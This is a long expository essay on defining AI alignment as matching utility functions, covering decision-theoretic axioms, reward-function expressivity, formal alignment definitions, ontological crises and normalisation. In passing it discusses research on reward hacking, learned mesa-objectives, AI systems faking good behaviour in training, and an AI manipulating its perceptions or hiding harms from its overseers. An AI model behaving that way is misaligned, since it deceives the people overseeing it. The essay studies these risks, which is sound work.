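# Alignment as Similarity of Utility Functions, and the Problem of Inferring Utility from Behaviour

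## Preferences, utility functions and policies

On one common understanding, two agents, whether two people or a person and an AI system that works for them, are aligned when they want the same things. This definition leaves out how much they want each thing. Two drivers may both want to arrive early and alive, yet disagree about every chance to overtake because one accepts more risk than the other to save a minute. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires, represents how much an agent wants each outcome with a utility function, which assigns a number to each one. This makes the definition exact, so that two agents are aligned if they have the same utility function, or nearly the same. Applying it requires finding out which utility function an agent has, and usually the only evidence is what the agent does.

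### Preferences over lotteries

A preference ordering ranks options from worst to best, possibly with ties. Any numbers that put the options in the same order represent it equally well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 represent this ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 1,000. The ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is almost as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam.

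Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived the distances between utilities from choices between gambles. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. We can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, the same as the lottery's expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, which here is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

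The calculation assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility, which needs justification. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem replaces this assumption with four conditions on preferences, called axioms. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) proved the function's existence and uniqueness (discussed below) in Lean 4, a programming language that checks every step of a proof.

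Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and being indifferent between them counts as a comparison. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) contrast someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana with someone who cannot weigh justice against mercy. Only the second person violates completeness. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff would pay for each trade around the cycle and end up where it started with less money.

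Continuity means that for any worst, middling and best option, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middling one, as the traveller's 3/4 was. So no outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, ruins a lottery. Many people reject this when the bad outcome is death and the good one is ten dollars, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. The last axiom is independence. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, and two equally weighted coins both give chocolate on tails. The agent must then prefer the coin that gives an apple on heads to the one that gives a banana, because the chocolate is common to both and should make no difference.

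Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. Maurice Allais published the classic case in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn. One option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the remaining one. Many people take the sure $2,400. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, the choice is between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many people now choose the bigger prize. No utility function yields both choices, because the first implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies that it is smaller. A person with these preferences therefore has no utility function, or at best one that approximates their preferences. Whether such a person is irrational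 is still disputed.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities in their lotteries as given, where Leonard Savage later derived them from the agent's choices too.

### What the numbers leave open

Where the axioms hold, they determine the utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number and adding any constant gives a function that represents the same preferences. For example, the transformation u′ = 4u + 1 gives the traveller's Amsterdam a utility of 1, Cardiff 5 and Bangkok 4, so Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up the scale. Every lottery's expected utility changes by the same formula, so their ranking stays the same.

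No other kind of change is harmless. Once the two ends of the scale have their numbers, the lotteries that the agent finds equally good determine the utility of everything in between. Squaring the original numbers, for instance, gives 0, 0.5625 and 1. The three cities keep their order, but the lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff still has an expected utility of 0.75, which is now higher than Bangkok's 0.5625, even though the traveller is indifferent between them.

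Every permitted change to a utility function preserves the ratios between differences in utility. Bangkok is three times as far above Amsterdam as it is below Cardiff, whether the scale runs from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5. The zero and the unit carry no information, so the same utility function represents two travellers who agree about every city and every lottery, even if the cities range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. Without some further assumption, identical utility functions therefore mean that two agents have identical preferences, but leave open how much is at stake for each.

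### Three things "utility" can mean

According to the entry *utility function* on LessWrong, an online forum, the number that a utility function gives to chocolate ice cream measures how strongly the agent pursues it compared with other things. The agent does not pursue the ice cream to obtain some further thing called utility, although talk of a function that represents preferences can easily suggest this. People can still disagree about what the number describes. Someone who attributes a utility function to an agent may mean that it summarises the agent's choices, describes something in the agent's mind, or records what is good for the agent.

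The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that the content of an economic theory is what it implies about choice, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists work from broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if choices are the only evidence economists ever have, preferences could still be real mental states that explain those choices. The reply refutes the claim that talk of utility cannot mean anything beyond behaviour, but it does not establish that any particular mind or machine contains something structured like a utility function.

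The same division exists in AI research. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the objective that a system appears to pursue, judged by its behaviour, its behavioural objective. If the system works by searching for actions or plans that score well on some internal criterion, they call that criterion its mesa-objective. Behavioural objectives are easy to attribute, since even a bottle cap "maximises" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The objective used to train the system is a third kind, and it may not match what the system ends up pursuing. They give the example of a program trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training behaviour equally well. The two objectives lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors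 and red objects that are not doors.

A utility function that represents a person's preferences need not measure their welfare. A parent may prefer that a child get the last seat in the lifeboat, and a utility function that represents this preference does not show what is good for the parent. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, argues that utility and welfare can differ even when preferences are entirely about oneself. Suppose that the goodness of a day is the number of hours a person spends thinking about philosophy. One hour for certain and an even gamble between two hours and none have the same expected goodness, yet the person may reasonably regard the risk as bad and prefer the certain hour. Utility then rises more and more slowly as goodness rises, so it does not measure goodness. Kenneth Arrow warned in 1951 that the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale has no special ethical standing, because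 one could equally use the square of that utility and describe the person as maximising the expected value of its square root. John Harsanyi disagreed, and took the scale to show how much importance people attach to their various goals. Broome suspects that Harsanyi's argument relied mostly on the word "utility".

So the definition of alignment depends on how "utility function" is interpreted. Agents that make the same choices may have different internal objectives. An adviser with exactly the same preferences as a client would gamble just as the client does, whether or not gambling was good for the client.

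### Acting over time

Choosing a holiday is a single decision. Most of the vocabulary for agents that act repeatedly comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

As an example, a fisher works a lake that starts each season in one of two states, full or thin, and chooses between two actions, sparing the lake or stripping it. Sparing a full lake brings in 5 tonnes and leaves it full. Stripping a full lake brings in 6 tonnes and leaves it thin. Sparing a thin lake brings in nothing but lets it recover, while stripping it brings in 1 tonne and keeps it thin. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, for example "spare a full lake, strip a thin one". Policies may also involve chance, such as tossing a coin each season. A reward function gives a number for each state and action, here the tonnes landed,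 and the agent adds these up over time.

Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 1/2, a tonne next season is worth half a tonne now, and a tonne the season after that is worth a quarter. A fisher who starts with a full lake and always spares it gets 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ..., which comes to 10. One who starts with a full lake but strips it whenever it is full and spares it when it is thin gets 6 + 0 + 1.5 + 0 + ..., which comes to 8.

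A reward function in effect divides utility into amounts for each step. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over lotteries between histories, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then supplies a utility u(h) for each history h. If the reward for a further step t after history h is the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h), the rewards always add up to the right total, but each one may depend on everything that came before it. The standard tool is a Markov reward function, which depends only on the latest step, and for that Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same first step to the front of two histories may shrink the gap in preference between them by some factor, possibly to nothing, but may not reverse it. That factor is the discount, and the utility of a history becomes the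 reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

Some intelligible preferences fail this condition. Suppose a fisher wants to strip the lake exactly once in a lifetime. The fisher prefers a history with one stripping to a history with none, but adding a season of stripping to the start of both reverses the preference, because the totals are now two and one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express, such as taking different actions in two states when it doesn't matter which action is taken in which state. A richer description of the state can sometimes solve the problem. If the states "full" and "thin" also included a count of past strippings, rewards for single seasons would be enough to express the fisher's preference.

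A policy leads to a history, or to a probability distribution over histories if the world or the policy is random, so it also has an expected value. The table gives the values of the four fixed policies when the lake starts full, for the fisher above, an impatient fisher with a discount factor of 1/10, and a warden who gets a reward of 1 for every season that begins with the lake full.

| When the lake is full | When the lake is thin | Fisher, discount 1/2 | Impatient fisher, discount 1/10 | Warden, discount 1/2 |
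|---|---|---|---|---|
| spare | spare | 10 | 5.56 | 2 |
| spare | strip | 10 | 5.56 | 2 |
| strip | spare | 8 | 6.06 | 1.33 |
| strip | strip | 7 | 6.11 | 1 |

The top two rows are equal because a fisher who spares a full lake never encounters a thin one, so an observer could not tell which of the two policies this fisher had, however long they watched.

Regret is the value an agent loses by following a given policy instead of the best one, as measured by a given reward function. Always stripping has a regret of 3 for the patient fisher and 0 for the impatient one, although both count the same tonnes of fish. The values of all the policies matter, not just the highest, because an agent that learns or plans imperfectly may end up with any of these policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) therefore includes a stronger test of whether a reward function expresses a task, which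 requires the function to put all policies in the right order.

If the impatient fisher runs the lake, the warden suffers a regret of 1, the largest that any of the four policies can cause. The patient fisher's favourite policies cause the warden no regret. The two have quite different reward functions, since the patient fisher is rewarded for landing fish and the warden for full lakes, but each of the patient fisher's values in the table is 3 times the warden's plus 4. This is a positive affine transformation, so they have the same preferences over the policies in the table and over every lottery between them.

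## From identical utility functions to matching preferences

AI researchers worry that a system might fake good behaviour during training, or might learn a goal that agrees with the intended one only on its training examples. They usually describe these dangers as a mismatch between the utility function the system learned and the one people wanted it to have. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they then try to solve the problem by matching the two functions closely. But it isn't obvious what would count as a match.

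### Equal numbers, higher numbers, the same order

In *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*, Gordon Worley (2018) describes his attempt to define formally what it means for an AI to be aligned with human values. He started from decision theory and revised his definition several times. In each version, A is the AI, H is humanity treated as a single agent, and U_A and U_H are their utility functions.

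The obvious starting point is U_A = U_H, but Worley gave it up for two reasons. Humanity may not have consistent preferences, in which case there is no U_H to copy. An AI will also probably have preferences about things that people don't care about, such as which of two equivalent versions of its own code it runs after rewriting itself, and he saw no need to forbid these. A simpler problem is that multiplying U_A by 4 and adding 1 makes the equation false without changing what A wants.

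Worley next considered requiring U_A(x) ≥ U_H(x) for every option x, so that A values each option at least as much as H does. In his counterexample, the options are killing one person and killing ten. H assigns them utilities of 2 and 1, and A assigns them 4 and 3. The condition holds, yet A assigns ten deaths a higher utility than H assigns one. He granted that A would still choose the single death, but feared that this "preference inversion" would cause trouble for anyone reasoning about a joint utility function for A and H.

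The example doesn't show misalignment, because U_A is U_H + 2. This is a positive affine transformation, so A and H agree about both options and every lottery between them. The sum of the two functions also ranks one death above ten, by 6 to 4. A better counterexample swaps A's numbers, so that A gives 3 to one death and 4 to ten. The condition still holds, since 3 is at least 2 and 4 is at least 1, but now A would rather kill ten people than one. As long as there are finitely many options, we can make any agent meet the condition by adding a large enough constant to its utility function, without changing its preferences.

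So Worley turned to the order of the options. He wanted A to prefer x to y whenever H does, and to be free to prefer either one when H is indifferent. He wrote this as:

If U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y), then U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

The formula does not match his intention. Suppose H is indifferent between x and y. Then U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) and U_H(y) ≤ U_H(x) are both true, so A's two numbers must be equal as well, and A has no freedom where it was supposed to have some. Where H does have a preference, the formula is too lenient, because A may be indifferent. An AI that cares about nothing whatsoever passes the test with everybody. The version that fits his description uses strict signs:

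If U_H(x) < U_H(y), then U_A(x) < U_A(y).

For example, a woman wants hot tea and doesn't care which way round the table her robot carries it. The robot slightly prefers to go left.

| Outcome | Owner's utility | Robot's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hot tea, robot goes left | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hot tea, robot goes right | 1 | 1 |
| Cold tea, robot goes left | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cold tea, robot goes right | 0 | 0 |

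The robot ranks both outcomes with hot tea above both outcomes with cold tea, so it satisfies the strict condition. It doesn't satisfy the original formula because it isn't indifferent about the route.

### Why the freedom disappears under uncertainty

Agents rarely get to choose between certain outcomes. *Values*, an overview of the ways an agent can represent what it is trying to achieve, points out that a ranking of outcomes can't guide an agent whose action might turn out well or badly. For alignment to apply to such choices, the strict condition must hold for lotteries too.

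The robot then fails. Suppose the tea has a 55 per cent chance of arriving hot if the robot goes right, and a 50 per cent chance if it goes left. The owner prefers the right-hand route, but the robot goes left, because its expected utility is 0.55 for going right and 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.6 for going left. A weaker preference for the left would make such conflicts rarer but not remove them. If the robot's bonus for going left were 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would still choose wrongly whenever the right-hand route raised the chance of hot tea by less than 0.001.

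The same thing happens to any two agents that have utility functions over a finite set of outcomes, provided that H isn't indifferent to everything. Suppose that H is indifferent between x and y, but A prefers x. If we mix into y a tiny chance of something H likes better, H strictly prefers the new y to x. A still prefers x if the chance is small enough, because its expected utility for y hardly changes. That violates the strict condition. If H likes nothing better than y, we can instead mix a tiny chance of something worse into x, with the same result. A must therefore be indifferent wherever H is.

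We can rescale both agents' utility functions so that H's worst outcome has utility 0 and H's best outcome has utility 1. If another outcome z has utility p for H, then H is indifferent between z and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. A must also be indifferent between them, so z has utility p for A too. The rescaled functions are therefore equal for every outcome, which means that U_A is a positive affine transformation of U_H and the two agents have identical preferences.

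The strict condition lets A have preferences of its own only if it applies to sure outcomes alone. If it must also hold for lotteries, A can have none, not even between sure outcomes, although the condition looked more permissive than U_A = U_H. When applied to lotteries, the original formula admits only one additional agent, which is indifferent between all options.

An AI could keep private preferences if they had no weight against its owner's. For example, a robot that prefers going left might act on that preference only when both routes give its owner exactly the same chance of hot tea. This robot always does what its owner prefers, but it would not give up even the smallest chance of hot tea for its favourite route. Its preferences therefore violate continuity, so it has no utility function.

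There is more room if the person's own preferences are incomplete. Worley thought that real people violate the axioms too often to have utility functions, and his second formal statement therefore applies the order condition directly to preferences: if H finds y at least as good as x, then so does A. As before, we need the strict version to give A any freedom over ties. But now consider a judge who cannot weigh justice against mercy, and who prefers one sentence to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. An AI that gives justice and mercy equal weight would respect every preference the judge has, including those over lotteries. So would an AI that gives justice nine times the weight of mercy, although the two AIs would often recommend different sentences. A slight improvement to one option is enough to break a tie, but it doesn't help someone who cannot compare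 the options in the first place. (Worley's later statements replace options with experiences, and belong with the definitions that do without utility functions.)

### The same result for reward functions

In reinforcement learning, designers often train a system on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the one they care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is safe. They call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. If there are none, the pair is unhackable, and a system that improves its proxy score never lowers its true score.

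This is weaker than either version of the order condition, since each function may have ties where the other has a preference. Skalse and colleagues call the proxy a simplification if it drops some of the distinctions in the true reward function and adds none, which is roughly what Worley's formula permits. They call it a refinement if it only adds distinctions where the true function has ties, which is what Worley described in words.

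"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each really worth 1 when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic than both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable. Overlooking differences in the rooms' value can be harmless too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than the kitchen, worth 3.

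All of this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning the kitchen for certain has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning the attic with a probability of 60 per cent, and otherwise doing nothing, has a value of 0.6 on both, so it ranks higher on the proxy even though its true value is lower.

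Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may follow any policy, two reward functions that are unhackable relative to each other must rank all policies identically, unless one of them values every policy the same. The proof is short for policies that can depend on everything that has happened so far, because an agent can then choose randomly between two policies at the start and stick to its choice. Some policy is best by both functions, and some policy is worst by both. According to the first function, any other policy is exactly as good as a mixture that follows the best policy with some probability α and the worst policy otherwise. The same is true of the second function, with some probability β. If α and β differed, a mixture with a probability halfway between them would be better than the policy according to one function and worse according to the other, which unhackability rules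 out. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rankings are the same.

This result is harder to prove for policies that set the probability of each action separately in each state. In a hallway, for example, choosing a direction at random and keeping to it is different from choosing again at every step. But the result still holds, even if we consider only policies within a small margin of the best one, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

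With a finite list of policies, proxies can again differ from the true function without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues originally stated that such a proxy exists as long as at least two policies on the list differ in their visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. For example, if the list has only two policies and the true function ranks one higher, a proxy can only keep that ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally. Even when an unhackable proxy exists, there may be few ways for it to differ from the true function. In a world with two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible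 strict rankings. In each of those, only one pair of policies could be made equal without making all four equal.

They conclude that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to a function that captures broad human values. They also warn that their definition may be too strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make two functions hackable, even if the loss is tiny or no learning process would ever encounter those policies. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change. In practice we would settle for functions that are nearly the same, which requires a measure of the distance between them.

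### The word "I" in a utility function

So far U_A and U_H have assigned numbers to the same set of outcomes, but it is easy to violate this condition by mistake. Suppose that two copies of one program, each with the goal "gain resources", share a world that contains ten units of resources. Each copy tries to take everything from the other. If one holds r units, its utility is r and the other's is 10 − r, so the two copies rank states of the world in exactly opposite orders.

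The conflict arises because the goal contains a hidden "I", which refers to a different agent in each copy. We can't score a state of the world by "the resources I hold" until we know who "I" is. Charles V supposedly joked that he and Francis I of France agreed completely about Milan, since each wanted it for himself. They did fight over the city in the 1520s and 1530s, though O'Toole (2017), in *Quote*, found no record of the joke before 1853.

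Philosophers call an aim agent-relative if it refers back to whoever has it, and agent-neutral if it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for action* (2011), they have drawn this distinction in three main ways, which are incompatible with each other. They also disagree about what it applies to. *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy* recounts that Thomas Nagel applied it to values, reasons and principles, and Derek Parfit to moral theories and the aims they give people. For utility functions, a rough test is enough. An aim is agent-relative if giving it to somebody else would change the number assigned to at least one state of the world, and agent-neutral if it would not.

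Two egoists who each want to thrive fail this test. They would describe their aims in the same words, but if one is rich and the other is starving, the first assigns that state a high utility and the second assigns it a low one. They may still agree about every outcome that can actually occur, like two climbers on one rope who will either both survive or both fall. If one climber could survive by cutting the rope, they would no longer agree. By contrast, two people who both want a particular child to thrive have the same utility function over all states of the world, and each would gladly let the other care for the child if the other were better at it.

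Two agents' preferences match when they rank states of the world the same way, even if they word their aims differently. "I want my child to thrive" is agent-relative, but the two parents of one child have no conflict when they both say it, because they mean the same child. Two parents of different children may say the same sentence and compete for the last place at a school. An assistant should therefore share its user's ranking of states of the world, not the sentence she would use to express it. If she wants to eat breakfast, the assistant should want her to eat it, rather than want to eat breakfast itself.

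Moral rules are a harder case. *Value and Agent-Relative Reasons* explains that many philosophers use the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons to separate deontology from consequentialism. For consequentialists, the value of a state of affairs does not depend on who is judging it, so two people who hold the same consequentialist theory can share one utility function. A deontologist may follow the rule "I must not lie" and refuse to tell one lie even to prevent five lies by someone else. A utility function that represents this rule counts only the agent's own lies. Two people who live by the rule therefore have the same morals but different utility functions, and are not aligned by this definition. An AI with the same function as one of them would try to stop her from lying but would have no objection to telling lies of its own. Most people who wanted an honest assistant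 would want the AI's rule to forbid the AI's own lies.

### Agents that divide up the world differently

Even after we replace every "I" with a name, the two functions may not share a domain. An agent evaluates the world as its own model describes it, and two agents usually have different models. A single agent's model can also change over time. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its model with a quantum one that may not include atoms, and its utility function no longer gives a number to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

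One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility over what the agent perceives, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and an agent that values only its perceptions may manipulate them. The definition would also not give two agents with different senses a common domain for their utility functions.

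De Blanc proposes translating the agent's utility function from its old model to its new one. A map takes each state in the new model to a state in the old one, or to several old states with a probability for each. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states it maps to. The map must depend on how the models work, not on how their states are labelled, and it should match states nearly one to one if the models have nearly the same structure. To find such a map, de Blanc looks for translations in both directions that let each model stand in for the other. For example, if we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back, the result should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also lead the agent to expect the same perceptions.

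He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map in ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one, and did the same for the squares next to the ends. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

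The goal in this example is easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one. In the four-square corridor, the third square from the left is also the square next to the right end, but in the five-square corridor these are different squares. If whoever set the goal meant the third square from the left, the map is mostly wrong, and no one could have discovered this from the four-square model. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

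John Wentworth describes the corresponding problem between a person and an AI in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly value things they infer rather than perceive directly, such as trees or the happiness of someone they will never meet. Statisticians call these latent variables. People also want these things to be real, not just to appear so. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if its pictures show a genocide, but never notices a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may then learn to keep genocides out of the news. To learn the right lesson, it would have to know which features of its own model correspond to the people in the person's model.

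An AI's model of the world may have no features that correspond to the things a person values. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, but an accurate model of the world contains no ghosts. If the AI adopts the person's model, it will make bad predictions. If it keeps its own, some of the person's utility function may have no meaning. The pointers problem is to specify what it means for variables in the world, or in another agent's model, to correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model, and to find which variables do, if any.

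One commenter on the post objects that a highly capable AI will understand English, so people can identify the right variables by naming them. Another doubts this, because a person may use "fusion power generator" to mean something that includes safety features, while an AI may use the same words for whatever produces fusion most efficiently. Wentworth replies that an AI might understand a request perfectly and still not act on it, so its designers need to know where in the AI's model the relevant variables are. They need to know this to train an aligned AI, but to define one it is enough that the corresponding variables exist.

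### What a translation has to preserve

Suppose φ maps each state in the AI's model to a state in the person's model. We can naturally extend the definition by calling the AI aligned if its utility for each state s is U_H(φ(s)), up to a positive affine transformation. This isn't possible if the AI's model treats as one state several that the person ranks differently, as a model made only of newspaper photographs would. If the AI's model is more detailed than the person's, the lottery argument applies again. The AI must be exactly indifferent between any two states that φ maps to the same state, or it will eventually sacrifice something the person wants for the sake of a difference the person doesn't recognise.

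Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, add a requirement for AIs that learn from human feedback. They describe a person's ontology as a list of features, each present to some degree in any course of events, and assume that the person values a course of events by adding up its features, weighted by how much they like each one. Suppose a fishing boat's owner cares about tonnes of fish, while an AI's model records kilograms of cod and of pike. Adding the two weights and dividing by 1,000 translates the AI's features into the owner's, so if a tonne is worth 1 to the owner, the AI should value each kilogram at 0.001.

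The translation must also carry over what the person believes. If the crew hides stones under half a tonne of fish, and the owner praises them for landing a whole tonne, the AI has to attribute the praise to the tonne of fish the owner believed was there, or it will learn that the owner likes stones. Lang and Forré prove that if a linear translation gets both the features and the beliefs right, the AI's model can represent whatever values the person has and whatever feedback the person would give.

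Their result assumes that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that it does without knowing how the other thinks. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that once its value is known, one part gives no more information about the other. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if she could also work out its value from either part alone.

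The second condition is necessary because Bob could use a complete description of the first part as his latent variable. This is allowed, since it accounts for everything the two parts share. Alice's variable can then be a function of his only if the first part alone determines it. The same argument applies if Bob describes the second part instead. Conversely, if each part alone determines Alice's variable, then it is part of what the two parts share, which Bob's variables already account for.

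Temperature meets both conditions approximately. We can infer the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any sizeable portion of it, and once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about one portion from the details of a distant one. So de Blanc's agent might be able to keep its goal even though its new model has no atoms, as long as both models make the same predictions about the gas. The theorem also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. Whether heads or tails came up more often in one batch is nearly always clear from the other. The coin's bias therefore determines which side came up more often to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a single fair toss.

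Not everything that people value leaves such traces. In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes someone who pays to have their name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, the customer may never find out, even though they cared about the engraving itself. If no other part of the world reveals whether the name is there, the theorem doesn't guarantee that another agent's model has a variable for it.

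A map like φ also gives the same utility to all new states that look alike in the old model, so it cannot represent someone who learns of a difference between them and starts to care about it. Abram Demski argues in his comment on the post that no general rule imposed from outside should settle such cases. People often find out that something they valued doesn't exist or isn't what they thought, and they have views about how best to respond. He thinks an AI should learn to respond in ways people would endorse on reflection, and should also start from prior beliefs they would endorse. Otherwise, an AI with a perfect copy of someone's utility function might become convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese and act on plans that the person has good reason to distrust.

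## Measuring how similar two utility functions are

We can use the Euclidean distance to measure how far apart two utility functions are, but we have to normalise them first, because many different sets of numbers represent the same preferences. Normalising means applying a rule that turns all functions with the same preferences into a single representative. To calculate the distance, we take the difference between the two functions' utilities for each outcome, square these differences, add them up and take the square root. The traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were 0, 0.75 and 1. Without normalisation, a companion with the same preferences but utilities of 0, 75 and 100 is at a distance of about 124. If we shrink the traveller's utilities to 0, 0.0075 and 0.01, someone with exactly the opposite preferences and utilities of 0.01, 0.0025 and 0 is at a distance of only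 0.015.

### Fixing the range or the variance

Range normalisation gives an agent's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome 1. Variance normalisation subtracts the mean utility from each utility and divides the result by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If the three cities have equal weight, variance normalisation gives the traveller utilities of −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98.

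MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare such rules for the related problem of combining several people's preferences, or several moral theories' verdicts, without knowing how one scale converts into another. They suggest that each person or theory should have "equal say", and argue that range normalisation doesn't achieve this. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family with a lie. The absolutist theory puts almost every action at the top or bottom of its scale, so range normalisation makes one lie as bad as going from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom.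 Sophie must then tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001 per cent. Variance normalisation reduces that theory's influence, because a theory that puts every option far from its average has a large variance, so it is scaled down more.

MacAskill and colleagues also give a geometric argument for variance normalisation. If there are n outcomes, we can treat a utility function as a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each outcome. The functions that assign the same utility to every outcome form a straight line, and the further a function lies from this line, the more it can influence a joint decision. Its Euclidean distance from the line is proportional to its standard deviation, so functions with equal variance have equal influence. But if we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports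 range normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right measure. They prefer variance partly because it is also supported by a second argument, based on how much a theory gains from a small increase in its voting power.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with all three on finding a principled normalisation, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed in a certain sense. Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory under consideration.

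These objections concern how to combine utility functions. To measure similarity, we only need agents with the same preferences to get the same numbers, which both rules ensure, so we don't need to know whether one agent has more at stake than another. The choice of rule still affects which disagreements count most. Variance also depends on how much weight each outcome has, and MacAskill and colleagues take these weights from a decision-maker's prior probabilities of facing each option. They prefer to fix the scale once for all decisions, because changing it for every set of options can lead to recommending A over B, B over C and C over A.

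### Preferences that never affect a choice

Suppose Ann and Ben both give ice cream a utility of 1 and no ice cream a utility of 0, but Ann adds 9 if the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd. Neither can change the number of stars, so they always make the same choices. Ben's utilities run from 0 to 1 and Ann's from 0 to 10. After range normalisation, an ice cream is worth 1 to Ben and 0.1 to Ann, so anyone handing out ice cream to maximise the sum of normalised utilities would favour Ben. Variance normalisation also favours Ben, because if the four combinations of ice cream and stars are equally likely, an ice cream is worth 2 standard deviations to him and about 0.22 to Ann. The correlation between their utility functions is then only 0.11.

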